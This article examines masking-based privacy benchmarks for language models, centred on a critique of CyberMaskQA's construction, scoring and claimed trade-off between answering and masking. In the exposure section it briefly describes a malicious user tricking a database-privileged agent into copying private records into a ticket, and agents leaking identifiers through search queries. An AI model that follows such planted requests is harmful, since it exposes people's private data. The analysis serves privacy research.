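# Masking-Based Privacy Benchmarks for Language Models and Real Data Exposure

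## Private identifiers, masking and the routes by which data is exposed

Masking-based privacy benchmarks are test sets for language models in which each item has two versions. The raw version contains private identifiers, which are pieces of text that point to a person or private system, such as a name, username or IP address. The masked version replaces them with labels. Researchers use the pairs to score how well a model finds and replaces the identifiers, how well it answers questions once they are masked, or both. Anyone who chooses a model by such a score assumes that the score has predictive validity, meaning that it predicts how much private data will reach the wrong people once the model is in use.

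An analyst in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks, might receive an alert about a login over the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the internal network from outside. The analyst might then paste the log, including usernames and IP addresses, into a commercial cloud model and ask whether the login was legitimate. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in or manage such centres, and 19 reported using commercial cloud models there. Participants had to have experience with language models, so this proportion is not an estimate for the profession. One had entered a log file from a Cisco wireless controller into a model because the file's structure was unfamiliar. The security chief of a large international firm complained that employees forward data to their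 private email to put it into ChatGPT.

### Identifiers and masking

The table shows one line of such a log in three forms. The username and the phone come from an example item in *CyberMaskQA* (Gaddi, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity questions. The other details are fictitious.

| Form | Log line |
|---|---|
| Raw | `2026-03-14 08:52, k_patel, 203.0.113.24, Berlin, Android Pixel, unmanaged, VPNConnect` |
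| Placeholders | `[DATE], [USER_ACCOUNT], [IP_ADDRESS], [LOCATION], [HARDWARE], unmanaged, VPNConnect` |
| Surrogates | `2026-03-09 10:17, t_moreau, 198.51.100.61, Hamburg, Samsung Galaxy, unmanaged, VPNConnect` |

Masking, which many authors call redaction or sanitisation, replaces identifiers in a text. A placeholder is a label that gives the type of the missing value, and a surrogate is a realistic false value. The word "unmanaged" remains in all three lines. If company policy allows only managed devices, the analyst can answer the question from that word, and masking removes nothing the analyst needs. If the question were instead whether this user normally connects from Berlin, the placeholders would have removed the information needed to answer it.

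The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in guidance for government agencies (NIST (2023)), illustrates both methods with the name George Washington, which becomes either the placeholder PATIENT or the surrogate Abraham Polk. It adds that PRESIDENT would have been a poor choice of placeholder. Surrogates help hide any real name that the masking step missed, because it looks like one more false name, whereas it would stand out among placeholders. NIST cites a study in which reviewers could not tell missed real names from surrogates. With either method, restoring the real values later requires keeping a table that links them to their replacements, and anyone who obtains that table can undo the masking.

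Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other information. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) divides PII into direct and indirect identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name, an email address or a social security number, belongs to one person and identifies them on its own. Indirect identifiers, also known by the older term quasi-identifiers, identify a person only in combination. For example, gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of the US population, according to an estimate cited in the paper.

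In the log line, `k_patel` is a direct identifier for anyone who has the staff directory. The city, the phone and the minute of the login are indirect identifiers. The IP address is harder to classify, since an internet provider can often link it to a subscriber but most other people cannot. Logs also contain host names and file paths, which identify private systems rather than people. Both are useful to an attacker, and Gaddi and colleagues include them among the 12 types of identifier that they mask.

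Most masking tools work from a fixed list of types like this one. Pilán and colleagues call this de-identification and reserve "anonymisation" for removing everything that could lead back to the person. The difference matters because there is no limit to the kinds of indirect identifier, which can include a past journey or a number of criminal convictions. NIST recommends avoiding the term "anonymisation", arguing that no technical mechanism can guarantee that nobody will re-identify the data.

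### Five routes of exposure

Exposure means private data reaching someone who should not have it, by any route. The analyst's log can be exposed by five routes. The masking step can miss an identifier. A reader can identify the person from the text that remains. The model can disclose data in its output or in a tool call, which is a request to another program such as a search engine or a mail client. A later model trained on the log can reproduce it. And someone can obtain the log from storage or from one of the companies that help run the service.

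The most obvious failure is a missed identifier. In one CyberMaskQA item, a small open model masked the username and harmless action labels such as VPNConnect, but left the IP addresses and timestamps unmasked. Partial masking can give no protection. If a username occurs five times and the model masks only four occurrences, a reader can still see the username.

Re-identification means working out whom a masked text is about, and it can happen even when the masking tool makes no mistakes. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. *AgentDoxx* (2026) later tested the full public dataset of 1,250 interviews and found a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them on a first pass, though a candidate is not a confirmed identity. A reader can also learn something private about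 a person without finding that person's record. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a set of court cases in which every defendant of one nationality received the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a person of that nationality is in the set also knows that person's verdict.

In the third route, a model that holds identifiers exposes them through its actions. For example, a model with web access that is asked about a suspicious login might put the employee's IP address into a search query, which would disclose the address to the search company. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) concludes that sensitive data can leak at any step an agent takes, so checking only the final answer would miss the leak in the query. Attackers can also provoke such leaks. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a case in which a malicious user tricked an agent with broad database privileges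 into reading private records and writing them into a ticket.

Recall of training data is the risk that researchers have studied longest. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, describe an attack that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Mireshghallah and Li think that research has overstated this risk for the vast web corpora used in initial training, because models rarely reproduce text word for word if it occurs only a few times there. They take the risk more seriously for fine-tuning, the later training on smaller datasets that a model passes over more often. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats memorisation as fundamentally distinct from inference. The two need different remedies, because keeping the log out of training prevents a model from memorising it but does not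 stop the model from inferring information about a person from text it has never seen.

Whether the analyst's log is used for training depends on the contract. Mireshghallah and Li report that by late 2025 the large providers trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out, while enterprise customers had stronger protection. An employee who moves a log to a personal account therefore leaves it with weaker protection.

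The last route needs no action by the model. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the web interfaces of 42 chat platforms, 21 of which leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers, the scripts that websites embed for advertising and analytics. Nine leaked the user's prompts verbatim. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an open storage bucket with 17.6 million files belonging to the AI service 302.ai. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody had confirmed malicious access. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents. Courts can prolong the risk, as when a US federal order of May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted.

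Research on these routes has been uneven. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with recall of training data or with protecting chats from direct leakage. Only 8% or less dealt with agents or inference.

Where the masking happens matters as much as how well it works. If the analyst's computer masks the log first, fewer identifiers reach the provider, so less can leak through the trackers, the storage bucket or any later training run. If the cloud model does the masking, the provider has already received the raw log. For this reason, Gaddi and colleagues chose models small enough to run locally.

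### Three meanings of "privacy preservation"

Authors use "privacy preservation" to mean at least three different things, and readers can easily think a score for one measures another.

A model's ability to preserve privacy can mean three things. The first is skill at masking, which is what Gaddi and colleagues mean when they describe their masking task as a test of this ability. The second is usefulness on masked text. If a model can tell from a line with placeholders that a login breaks company policy, the analyst can withhold the identifiers, so the model's competence protects privacy indirectly. The third is restraint with identifiers that the model can see. Brown and colleagues have this in mind when they require a privacy-preserving model to reveal secrets only in the right contexts and to the right people. They point out that people keep secrets this way, by remembering them and judging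 whom to tell.

A model may have one of these three abilities without the others. It could label every username in a log correctly and later, with the raw log still in its memory, tell a stranger where `k_patel` was on Saturday morning. Another model could withhold such details but fail to produce a clean masked copy.

Skill at masking is the easiest of the three to count. Suppose a log contains 10 labelled identifiers. A cautious model masks 14 spans of text, and 9 of them are labelled identifiers. Its recall, the share of labelled identifiers that it masked, is 9/10, or 0.90. Its precision, the share of masked spans that were labelled identifiers, is 9/14, or 0.64. Low recall leaves private data visible; low precision removes text that the reader may need. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

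F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the cautious model this gives 0.75. A sparing model that masks only 6 spans, all of them correct, has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.60 and the same F1 of 0.75. Yet the sparing model leaves four identifiers in the log, while the cautious one leaves only one. F1 gives equal weight to a missed identifier and a needless mask, which is reasonable for extracting names from news articles but doubtful for privacy. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *RedactionBench* that F1 is nonetheless the dominant measure in the field.

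Restraint is harder to score because the right answer depends on who is asking. The usual framework for it is contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular contexts, such as medicine or the workplace, and treats it as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things to specify before judging a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). A login record that goes from the VPN server to the company's own analyst for an investigation breaks no norm. If the same record went to an advertising tracker, the recipient and terms would be different,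 and the employee could fairly object.

The theory also gives meaning to the "should not" in the definition of exposure, and it shows a limit of masking by type. A label such as [IP_ADDRESS] records only the type of information, which is one of the five things on Nissenbaum's list. Brynjólfsson and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which is harmless in a public directory but private in a medical record. A tool that masks every phone number treats both cases the same way.

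### From a benchmark score to a forecast

A high benchmark score shows that a model will expose little private data only if five separate premises hold. If any of them fails, the score can rise while exposure stays the same.

1. The score measures privacy. It reflects protection of private data, and not some other ability, such as answering multiple-choice questions or keeping to an output format.
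2. The labels cover what is private. The spans that the benchmark's authors marked are the ones whose disclosure would do harm or break a norm where the model is in use. Brynjólfsson and colleagues doubt this of the most popular datasets, on which a high score may show only agreement with the dataset's own conventions.
3. The test items resemble real text. A model that does well on them does about as well on the logs and documents that people actually paste.
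4. Masked text no longer identifies anyone. Once the labelled spans are gone, nobody can work out the person from the rest, even with a search engine and a capable model.
5. The remaining routes are minor or move with the score. Exposure through outputs, tool calls, training and storage either adds little to the total or falls as the score goes up.

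## How a benchmark of raw and masked items is built and scored: CyberMaskQA

CyberMaskQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the daily work of a company's security staff. Each item has a question, four possible answers and a context containing the files needed to answer, such as session logs and access policies. Every item also has a masked copy. Gaddi and colleagues, who published the benchmark in May 2026, scored four small open models on choosing the right answer and on producing the masked copy. They concluded that the models that were better at answering were worse at masking. If they are right, a company that wants one local model for both tasks must accept weaker performance on one of the tasks.

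### Writing the questions

CyberMaskQA began with 30 base questions drawn from security standards, including NIST publications and the rules under HIPAA, the US law on health information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then set each question in several invented organisations. The paper reports ten settings per question, but the 250 finished items average just over eight per question.

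The team included the settings so that nobody could answer the questions from general knowledge. For example, to decide whether a user called `tjones` may open a restricted database, a model has to find the user's role in one file, look up that role's permissions in another, and compare them with the database's access policy in a third.

Invented files can contradict each other, so human reviewers and Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, checked them. In one scenario, a contractor, `k_patel`, connects from Berlin, but the session record contained IP addresses that did not fit that location, so the team replaced them. The table shows each field of the corrected record next to its masked version, which applies the paper's label definitions.

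| Field | Raw | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Username | `contractor_k_patel` | `[USER_ACCOUNT]` |
| Role | `Contractor` | `[GROUP]` |
| First IP address | `31.16.188.104` | `[IP_ADDRESS]` |
| Second IP address | `31.16.188.108` | `[IP_ADDRESS]` |
| First location | `Berlin, Germany` | `[LOCATION]` |
| Second location | `Berlin, Germany` | `[LOCATION]` |
| Status | `Active` | `Active` |

Masking leaves only the status readable. The two IP addresses differ only in their last number, so after masking a reader cannot tell whether the contractor used one address or two. Masking would damage the `tjones` question more, because if a staff file lists 20 people and every username becomes [USER_ACCOUNT], nobody can find the role of the user in the question. Numbered labels, such as [USER_ACCOUNT_1], would keep each user linked to a role, but the labels in the paper are not numbered.

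The record also shows how a simple tool can miss part of an identifier. Elsewhere in the paper, the username is `k_patel`, without the `contractor_` prefix. A program that replaced only that shorter string would leave `contractor_[USER_ACCOUNT]`, which still reveals the person's role.

### Masking the questions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced the masked copies. Its prompt included definitions of 12 labels and three items that people had masked by hand.

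| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| USER_ACCOUNT | Names of people, usernames, user and employee IDs |
| IP_ADDRESS | IP addresses, with or without a port number |
| URL | Web addresses |
| FILE_PATH | Paths of files and directories |
| HOSTNAME | Names of machines on a network |
| SOFTWARE | Names of applications and system software |
| OS | Operating systems |
| HARDWARE | Devices, servers and other computing resources |
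| GROUP | Projects, teams and roles |
| IDENTIFIER | Other IDs, such as those of incidents or devices |
| LOCATION | Geographical locations |
| DATE | Dates and timestamps |

USER_ACCOUNT is the only label that mainly covers direct identifiers of people. Masking several of the others, such as SOFTWARE and OS, mostly protects the organisation, since an attacker who knows which programs a company runs can look for weaknesses in them. Users of the benchmark can switch labels off, for instance if they do not consider team names private. Two groups that count different labels could therefore report different recall for the same model.

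Each item in the dataset has a dictionary that links every original value to its label. The team uses this dictionary as the answer key for the masking task and calculates each model's recall and precision against it.

A capable commercial model masked the 250 items with the help of worked examples and written definitions. Reviewers found 115 masking failures, nearly one for every two items, and corrected them by hand. Gemini 3 Flash then searched for failures the reviewers had missed, and people decided on the cases it flagged.

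Many of the 115 failures came from base questions. If Claude failed to mask an identifier in a base question, the same failure could appear in the variants built from it, which Gaddi and colleagues call "Foundational Carry Over". Correcting the base question fixes most of the family at once, so the number of separate mistakes was probably well below 115. But a miss that nobody notices in a base question can also spread to its variants.

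The team expanded the dataset from 250 to 2,000 items by giving a model documents from NIST and OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and having it write new base questions in batches of ten. The paper is inconsistent about the number of base questions, describing a library of 60 but also the creation of 70 new ones. Each base question received 30 to 40 settings, so a single unnoticed miss could affect 30 to 40 items in the larger version, up from about eight.

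The team adjusted its prompts to prevent errors reviewers had seen before, such as IP addresses that did not match a location or job roles that should have had the GROUP label. The paper does not report how many masking failures occurred in the larger set. If the new prompts had made no difference, 2,000 items would have contained about 920 failures before correction.

An identifier mistakenly left out of the key would make a model that masks it score worse than one that leaves it visible. Suppose an item contains ten identifiers and the key lists nine. A model that masks all ten has a precision of 0.90, because its tenth mask counts as a mistake. A model that masks only the nine listed identifiers gets perfect precision and recall, even though it leaves a real identifier visible.

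Some disagreements with the answer key are also matters of opinion. Gaddi and colleagues found policy documents especially hard to mask because they contain phrases such as "privileged user" and "critical asset", which may be sensitive in one organisation and ordinary jargon in another. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 people to mask documents, the participants agreed with the researchers' labels on 89.4% of the identifiers that always need masking and 47.7% of the spans whose sensitivity depended on context. A model's precision on labels like GROUP may therefore partly measure whether it follows the benchmark's conventions.

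### Results for the four models

The team ran its tests on the 250-item version. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they are small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Each prompt contained one worked example. For the questions, the models had to reply with only A, B, C or D. For masking, they had to return the whole item in JSON, a structured text format, with placeholders in the context, question and answer options.

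| Model | Accuracy | Right answers out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0% | 195 |
| InternLM3-8B | 76.4% | 191 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% | 188 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.8% | 102 |

The counts in the last column follow from the percentages. The top three models are close, with seven questions separating Llama from Qwen. If the 250 items were independent, the 95% margin of error on Llama's score would be about 5 percentage points either way, which is wider than that gap.

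The items are not independent, however, because they come from only 30 base questions. A model that misunderstands one base question will probably fail several of its variants. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of items, m is the average number of items per base question, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The paper does not report ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the 250 items would carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the margin of error on Llama's score would grow to about 11 points. Ministral's result would still differ clearly from the others, but the order of the top three would mean very little.

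Accuracy also varied with the kind of question. Most models did best on threat detection, where Llama scored 95.8% and both InternLM and Qwen scored 89.6%. Gaddi and colleagues think this is because a single log entry is often enough to answer these questions. Questions about identity and access, like the one about `tjones`, were the hardest.

Ministral had the highest average recall on masking, 92.5%, with a precision of 61.7%, which gives an F1 score of 0.74. For every 100 identifiers in the key, it missed seven or eight and masked about 57 pieces of text that were not in the key. Qwen also masked a lot of text, while Llama masked less and missed more identifiers.

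Recall varied widely by identifier type. Averaged over the four models, it was above 95% for file paths and dates. IP addresses were also among the easier types, as expected from their fixed pattern of four numbers. But Llama left every IP address visible in one item, so a good average for a type doesn't guarantee that a model will mask it well in a particular log.

The models had the most trouble with the IDENTIFIER label, which covers values with no common format, such as INC-20481, an incident number, and LAB-SEQ-07, a piece of equipment. Recall for this label was between 79% and 95%, but precision was low because the models masked almost anything that looked like an ID, including harmless numbers. Gaddi and colleagues suggest applying fixed rules for this label after the model runs. That seems sensible within one company, which knows the format of its own ticket numbers, but the rules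 would have to be rewritten for another company.

### Does better answering come with worse masking?

Llama came first in answering and last in masking, and Ministral did the opposite. Gaddi and colleagues infer that the tasks need different abilities, and that precise reasoning helps a model answer while a conservative style helps it mask. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that more accurate models "consistently exhibit weaker data masking performance".

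Four models are too few to justify the word "consistently". If a model's rank in answering had nothing to do with its rank in masking, the best answerer would have a 1/4 chance of coming last in masking. The worst answerer would then have a 1/3 chance of taking first among the three remaining places, so the chance of both is 1/12, or about 8%. The opposite pattern, in which one model is best at both tasks and another is worst at both, is equally likely and would have looked just as meaningful. The paper's plot has more than four points because it shows each model separately in four categories of question, but the points still come from only four models.

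The pattern also depends heavily on Ministral. The other three models differ in accuracy by less than 3 points, and their order may well change on another test. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports the reverse order for two of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73 of 100 questions correctly on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against about 53 for Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen led by 87 to 77. Neither test involves reading company logs, so Llama may be better at CyberMaskQA, but the results make it hard to treat Llama as the stronger reasoner in general.

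Ministral's low accuracy of 40.8% partly reflects its failure to follow a formatting instruction. Gaddi and colleagues say that it often wrote a long justification before its answer letter, and that their program then failed to extract the answer and counted the reply as wrong, even when the reasoning was correct.

The paper does not report how many extractions failed. They would explain the whole gap between Ministral and Qwen if the program failed to extract an answer from roughly 114 of Ministral's 250 replies, or 46%. This estimate is based on Ministral's 102 right answers and assumes that its true accuracy was the same as Qwen's, 75.2%, and that the unreadable replies were right as often as the readable ones.

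Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured losses of this kind in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, comparing fixed extraction rules with a language model that judged whether each answer was right. The model's verdicts matched 97.5% of 3,212 human verdicts. On multiple-choice tests, the fixed rules understated the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 by 23.3 points. The rules found nearly all of its answers but failed to match many of them to the key. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 lost 23.8 points and fell about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models.

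If Ministral had lost as much to extraction as that Qwen model, its corrected accuracy on CyberMaskQA would be 64.6%, still the lowest. So extraction could explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The loss also depends on the prompt and the extraction rule. A Llama model was among the worst affected in that experiment, yet Llama came first on CyberMaskQA. Several other models in the experiment lost almost nothing.

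Weak reasoning about logs is unlikely to explain the whole 34-point gap between Ministral and Qwen2.5-7B in CyberMaskQA, because Ministral does well on other tests. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model, before its chat training, scored 79.3% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected edition of MMLU. Qwen 3 8B, a newer relative of the Qwen model in CyberMaskQA, scored 79.4%. After chat training, Ministral solved 87.6% of a set of mathematics problems.

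The cause of the long replies on CyberMaskQA remains unclear. Gaddi and colleagues attribute them to a training focus on long outputs, but Liu and colleagues give little support for this. They tried training the chat model on long chains of reasoning, which raised its science and mathematics scores, but they considered the resulting monologues undesirable in a chat model. The prompt may be the cause.

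A more tolerant grader would have avoided most of the difficulty. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found in early trials that its grading program marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Smaller models had this problem more often, though even OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. *Medmarks* then rewrote the program to accept the option's letter, its full text, or both.

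The masking comparison is also flawed because Gaddi and colleagues plot accuracy against recall, and a model can raise its recall by masking too much. A program that replaced every word with a placeholder would have perfect recall but could not answer any questions. Llama looks worst partly because it masked sparingly, though the paper describes its precision as better than Ministral's. A fairer test would adjust the prompts until the models had similar precision and then compare their recall.

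Results across categories do not fit a simple trade-off between reasoning and masking either. Threat detection questions were the easiest to answer, and the models also masked them well. A trade-off would make this unexpected, although easy questions could hide a conflict between the two abilities.

Across a wider range of models, however, masking and question-answering ability seem to rise together. Brynjólfsson and colleagues compared 35 model entries using R-Score, which rewards masking identifiers that must always be masked, penalizes masking harmless text, and does not penalize leaving ambiguous spans alone. Large commercial models that could call tools had the highest mean score, 0.71. The best small generative model, trained specially for this kind of work, scored 0.45. On a subset of 48 documents, the large models averaged 0.81, slightly above the human baseline of 0.77. These models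 are also far better at answering questions than any 8-billion-parameter model. The tools may have helped them, so the comparison is less clean than one between models without tools.

There is still some evidence that the tasks draw on different skills. In the same comparison, the best of the small classifiers based on BERT, an older type of model that labels pieces of text but does not write replies, scored 0.58, well above the best small generative model. So a model can mask fairly well without being able to reason about security, but this does not show that better reasoning makes a model worse at masking.

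If masking and answering are merely different skills, a company doesn't need one model that excels at both. It can run a small masking model on its own machines and send the masked text to a stronger model for the answer. This works only if the stronger model can still answer without the identifiers.

### The missing test on masked items

Every CyberMaskQA item has a raw and a masked copy, so the team could have asked each model the same question in both forms. The accuracy gap between the two forms would show how much a model's performance suffers without the identifiers. The paper supplies the masked copies but reports no accuracy on them.

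The trade-off in the paper therefore differs from the one an analyst faces. Gaddi and colleagues compare two skills across models, while an analyst with a suspicious login has usually chosen a model already and wants to know whether masking the log will make the answer worse. The analyst can't tell this from a recall of 92.5%, or from an accuracy of 78.0% if it was measured on raw logs. Ministral also masked about 57 unlisted pieces of text for every 100 listed identifiers, and some of those pieces might have been the facts needed to answer the question.

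Outside researchers could run the missing test with only 250 items and models that fit on one good computer. They could also count the failed extractions and regrade Ministral's replies. All of this requires access to the data. In the May 2026 paper, Gaddi and colleagues promise to release the dataset and the software that generated it once a venue accepts the paper.

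## What the accuracy gap between raw and masked items measures

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on raw items minus its accuracy on the same items after masking. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly when identifiers are visible and 70% when placeholders replace them has a gap of 10 percentage points. Gaddi and colleagues did not report this figure for CyberMaskQA, but other researchers have measured similar gaps on other material. Those gaps range from almost zero to almost 100 points, and most of the variation comes from the questions rather than the models.

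### Questions that need a masked value

Masking leaves some questions answerable, such as whether an unmanaged device breaks company policy, and removes the answer to others, such as whether an employee normally logs in from Berlin. The overall gap, G, is an average over these two kinds of question:

G = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of items whose answer needs a masked value, a is the accuracy lost on those items, and b is the accuracy lost on the rest. Suppose p is 0.2 and the model loses 60 points on the items that need a masked value and 2 points on the others. Then G = 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 2 = 13.6 points. In a test of 250 items, the model would get 30 fewer answers right among the 50 items that need a masked value and 4 fewer among the other 200.

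Loss a occurs because the information is gone, and a better model can do little except guess. Loss b occurs when masking lowers accuracy on questions it should not have affected, for example because the model misinterprets the placeholders or the masking tool removed too much. Better models and better masking tools can both reduce b.

The share p is a property of the test set. The same model would have a gap of 4.9 points at a help desk where 5% of questions needed a masked value, and 36.8 points in a fraud team where 60% did. A company can therefore use a published gap directly only if its own questions have about the same p as the benchmark. With separate figures for a and b, the company could estimate p from a sample of its own questions and calculate the gap it should expect.

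Weak models also tend to have small gaps because they have less accuracy to lose, so a gap means little without the raw accuracy. A model that guesses every answer has no gap. On CyberMaskQA's four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, Ministral's raw accuracy of 40.8% was only about 16 points above chance, while Llama's 78.0% was about 53 points above.

### Usefulness on masked text and restraint with raw text

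A model cannot disclose an item's labelled identifiers once masking has removed them all. Its accuracy on the masked item measures how useful it is after someone else has protected the data. It does not measure whether the model would withhold a username it could see. Accuracy on the raw item does not measure this either, particularly in a multiple-choice test, because a model that replies with a single letter cannot reveal an identifier. The gap between the two accuracies therefore gives no information about whether the model would withhold identifiers.

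Two invented models make the problem concrete. They are equally accurate on raw logs but differ in everything else.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on raw items | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on masked items | 78% | 50% |
| Accuracy gap | 2 points | 30 points |
| Written answers to 100 raw logs that repeat an identifier unnecessarily | 30 | 0 |

If the company sends raw logs, Model X might name an employee in an incident summary meant for an outside supplier, while Model Y would leave the name out. Someone who took a small gap as a sign of good privacy would still choose Model X.

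However, a small gap helps privacy indirectly by making masking practical. If the company masks its logs first, Model X has no usernames to repeat and still answers nearly as well as before. Model Y gets half its answers wrong on masked logs, which gives staff a reason to paste in the raw log instead.

How much masking helps depends on how often people do it. Suppose staff mask 90 of every 100 logs when they use Model X, but only 40 when they use Model Y. The provider then receives 10 raw logs from Model X users and 60 from Model Y users. Model X repeats identifiers in about three answers, and Model Y in none. A company that worries mainly about what the provider stores should prefer Model X, while one that worries about who reads the answers might prefer Model Y.

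The percentages in this example are guesses. Studies of masked text usually measure models rather than users, so they do not establish that people mask more when masking reduces accuracy less. A company could also make masking compulsory, and the gap would then measure the extra wrong answers that masking causes.

### The gap across different tasks

*The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison across many tasks. The researchers used an open-source program to replace names, places, organisations, dates and other details in standard tests with labels such as NAME, then gave both versions to three then-current models. The table shows the results for two of the models on seven of the tests.

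| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw → masked | Gap | GPT-4o, raw → masked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 95.8 → 95.5 | 0.3 | 93.9 → 93.1 | 0.8 |
| Judging what caused an event | 69.0 → 63.0 | 6.0 | 67.0 → 65.0 | 2.0 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 65.8 → 57.8 | 8.0 | 68.3 → 51.4 | 16.9 |
| Counting and calculating from a passage | 92.1 → 54.2 | 37.9 | 91.6 → 49.3 | 42.3 |
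| School mathematics problems | 96.9 → 44.6 | 52.3 | 57.6 → 25.5 | 32.1 |
| Working out dates | 92.8 → 40.6 | 52.2 | 90.8 → 19.6 | 71.2 |
| Tracking seven objects that people swap | 100.0 → 4.8 | 95.2 | 99.6 → 0.0 | 99.6 |

The number of masked items does not explain these differences. Masking changed 82% of the film reviews in the test set and 91% of the questions about causes, yet the models lost little accuracy on either. A reader can tell that a reviewer hated a film without knowing who starred in it. So p has to include only the items that can't be answered without an identifier, which may be far fewer than the items that contain one.

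In the swapping task, seven friends each buy a book and then trade with one another, and the question is who has which book at the end. Masking gives every friend the same label and every book the same label, so the puzzle can't be solved. Random guessing among the seven options would score about 14%. Claude and GPT-4o scored lower, apparently because they often declined to answer. In the examples that Pal and colleagues print, both models point out that the information is missing. The test counts this response as an error, although it is the one an analyst would want.

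Mistral 7B, a small open model, sometimes invented identities for the labels and reached the right option by luck. Its score on the swapping task fell by only 10 points, from 22.8% to 12.8%, because it had little accuracy to lose. Its gap therefore looks far better than Claude's, even though it did worse on the original task.

Pal and colleagues also tested Claude with the information most important to each task left visible. Its accuracy on the swapping task returned to 93%, but only because they had stopped masking the friends' names. On the mathematics problems, Claude scored 90.1% with names, places and organisations still masked, only 6.8 points below its raw accuracy. Masking names therefore lowers accuracy slightly on some tasks and severely on others.

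These models are two years old, and newer ones may handle odd labels better, which would reduce b. Newer models still cannot work out a date that is missing from their input, so a has probably changed much less.

In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) report much smaller losses, but on tasks where p is probably close to zero. They trained three text classifiers to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They used the original documents for training, which contained 86 private identifiers on average, and then tested the classifiers on masked ones. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 0.86 on the original text and 0.82 to 0.86 on masked text, depending on the classifier and the type of mask. Repeated runs varied by 0.01 to 0.02, so much of the difference could be noise.

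The team also sorted the documents into four groups by number of identifiers. Documents with more identifiers were harder to classify, but they were also longer, and masking made little extra difference to them. Saha and colleagues conclude that masking had little effect on usefulness in most of their tests. This is good evidence that b can be small, but it isn't much evidence about a, because whether a state violated someone's rights rarely depends on the person's name.

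Researchers can also use masking to check whether a question requires private information to answer. In *Continual Pretraining on Encrypted Synthetic Data for Privacy-Preserving LLMs*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model could learn from documents with encrypted identifiers. They needed questions that nobody could answer without the identifiers, so they wrote 72 multiple-choice questions about Chinese court cases and ran a control with masked versions.

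A model trained on unencrypted synthetic text about the cases answered 68% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 26.3% of the masked ones. The same model without this training scored 20.8% on the masked questions. The two masked scores correspond to 19 and 15 right answers out of 72, and guessing would give 18, or 25%. The model evidently needed the identifiers to answer the questions. In the formula, p was close to 1 and a was about 42 points.

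The same control could be used to estimate p for any benchmark with paired items. If several strong models reliably answer a masked item correctly, the item can be answered without the masked values. One attempt by one model would not be enough to show this, since a guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

### How the masking format changes the gap

A masking tool can hide the same identifiers in different ways, and the choice affects which questions a model can still answer. Suppose a user logs in from Berlin at 09:02 and from Singapore at 11:02, and an analyst asks whether one person could have made both logins. The answer is no, because nobody can travel that far in two hours, so someone may have stolen the password.

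| Format | First login | Second login | What a model can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | `k_patel, 09:02, Berlin` | `k_patel, 11:02, Singapore` | The journey is impossible |
| Plain placeholders | `[USER_ACCOUNT], [DATE], [LOCATION]` | `[USER_ACCOUNT], [DATE], [LOCATION]` | Nothing, since there could be two users or one |
| Numbered placeholders | `[USER_ACCOUNT_1], [DATE_1], [LOCATION_1]` | `[USER_ACCOUNT_1], [DATE_2], [LOCATION_2]` | One user, two places, unknown distance and time |
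| Random surrogates | `t_moreau, 09:14, Hamburg` | `t_moreau, 11:14, Bremen` | The journey is easy, which is the wrong answer |
| Surrogates that keep the distance | `t_moreau, 09:14, Hamburg` | `t_moreau, 11:14, Jakarta` | The journey is impossible |

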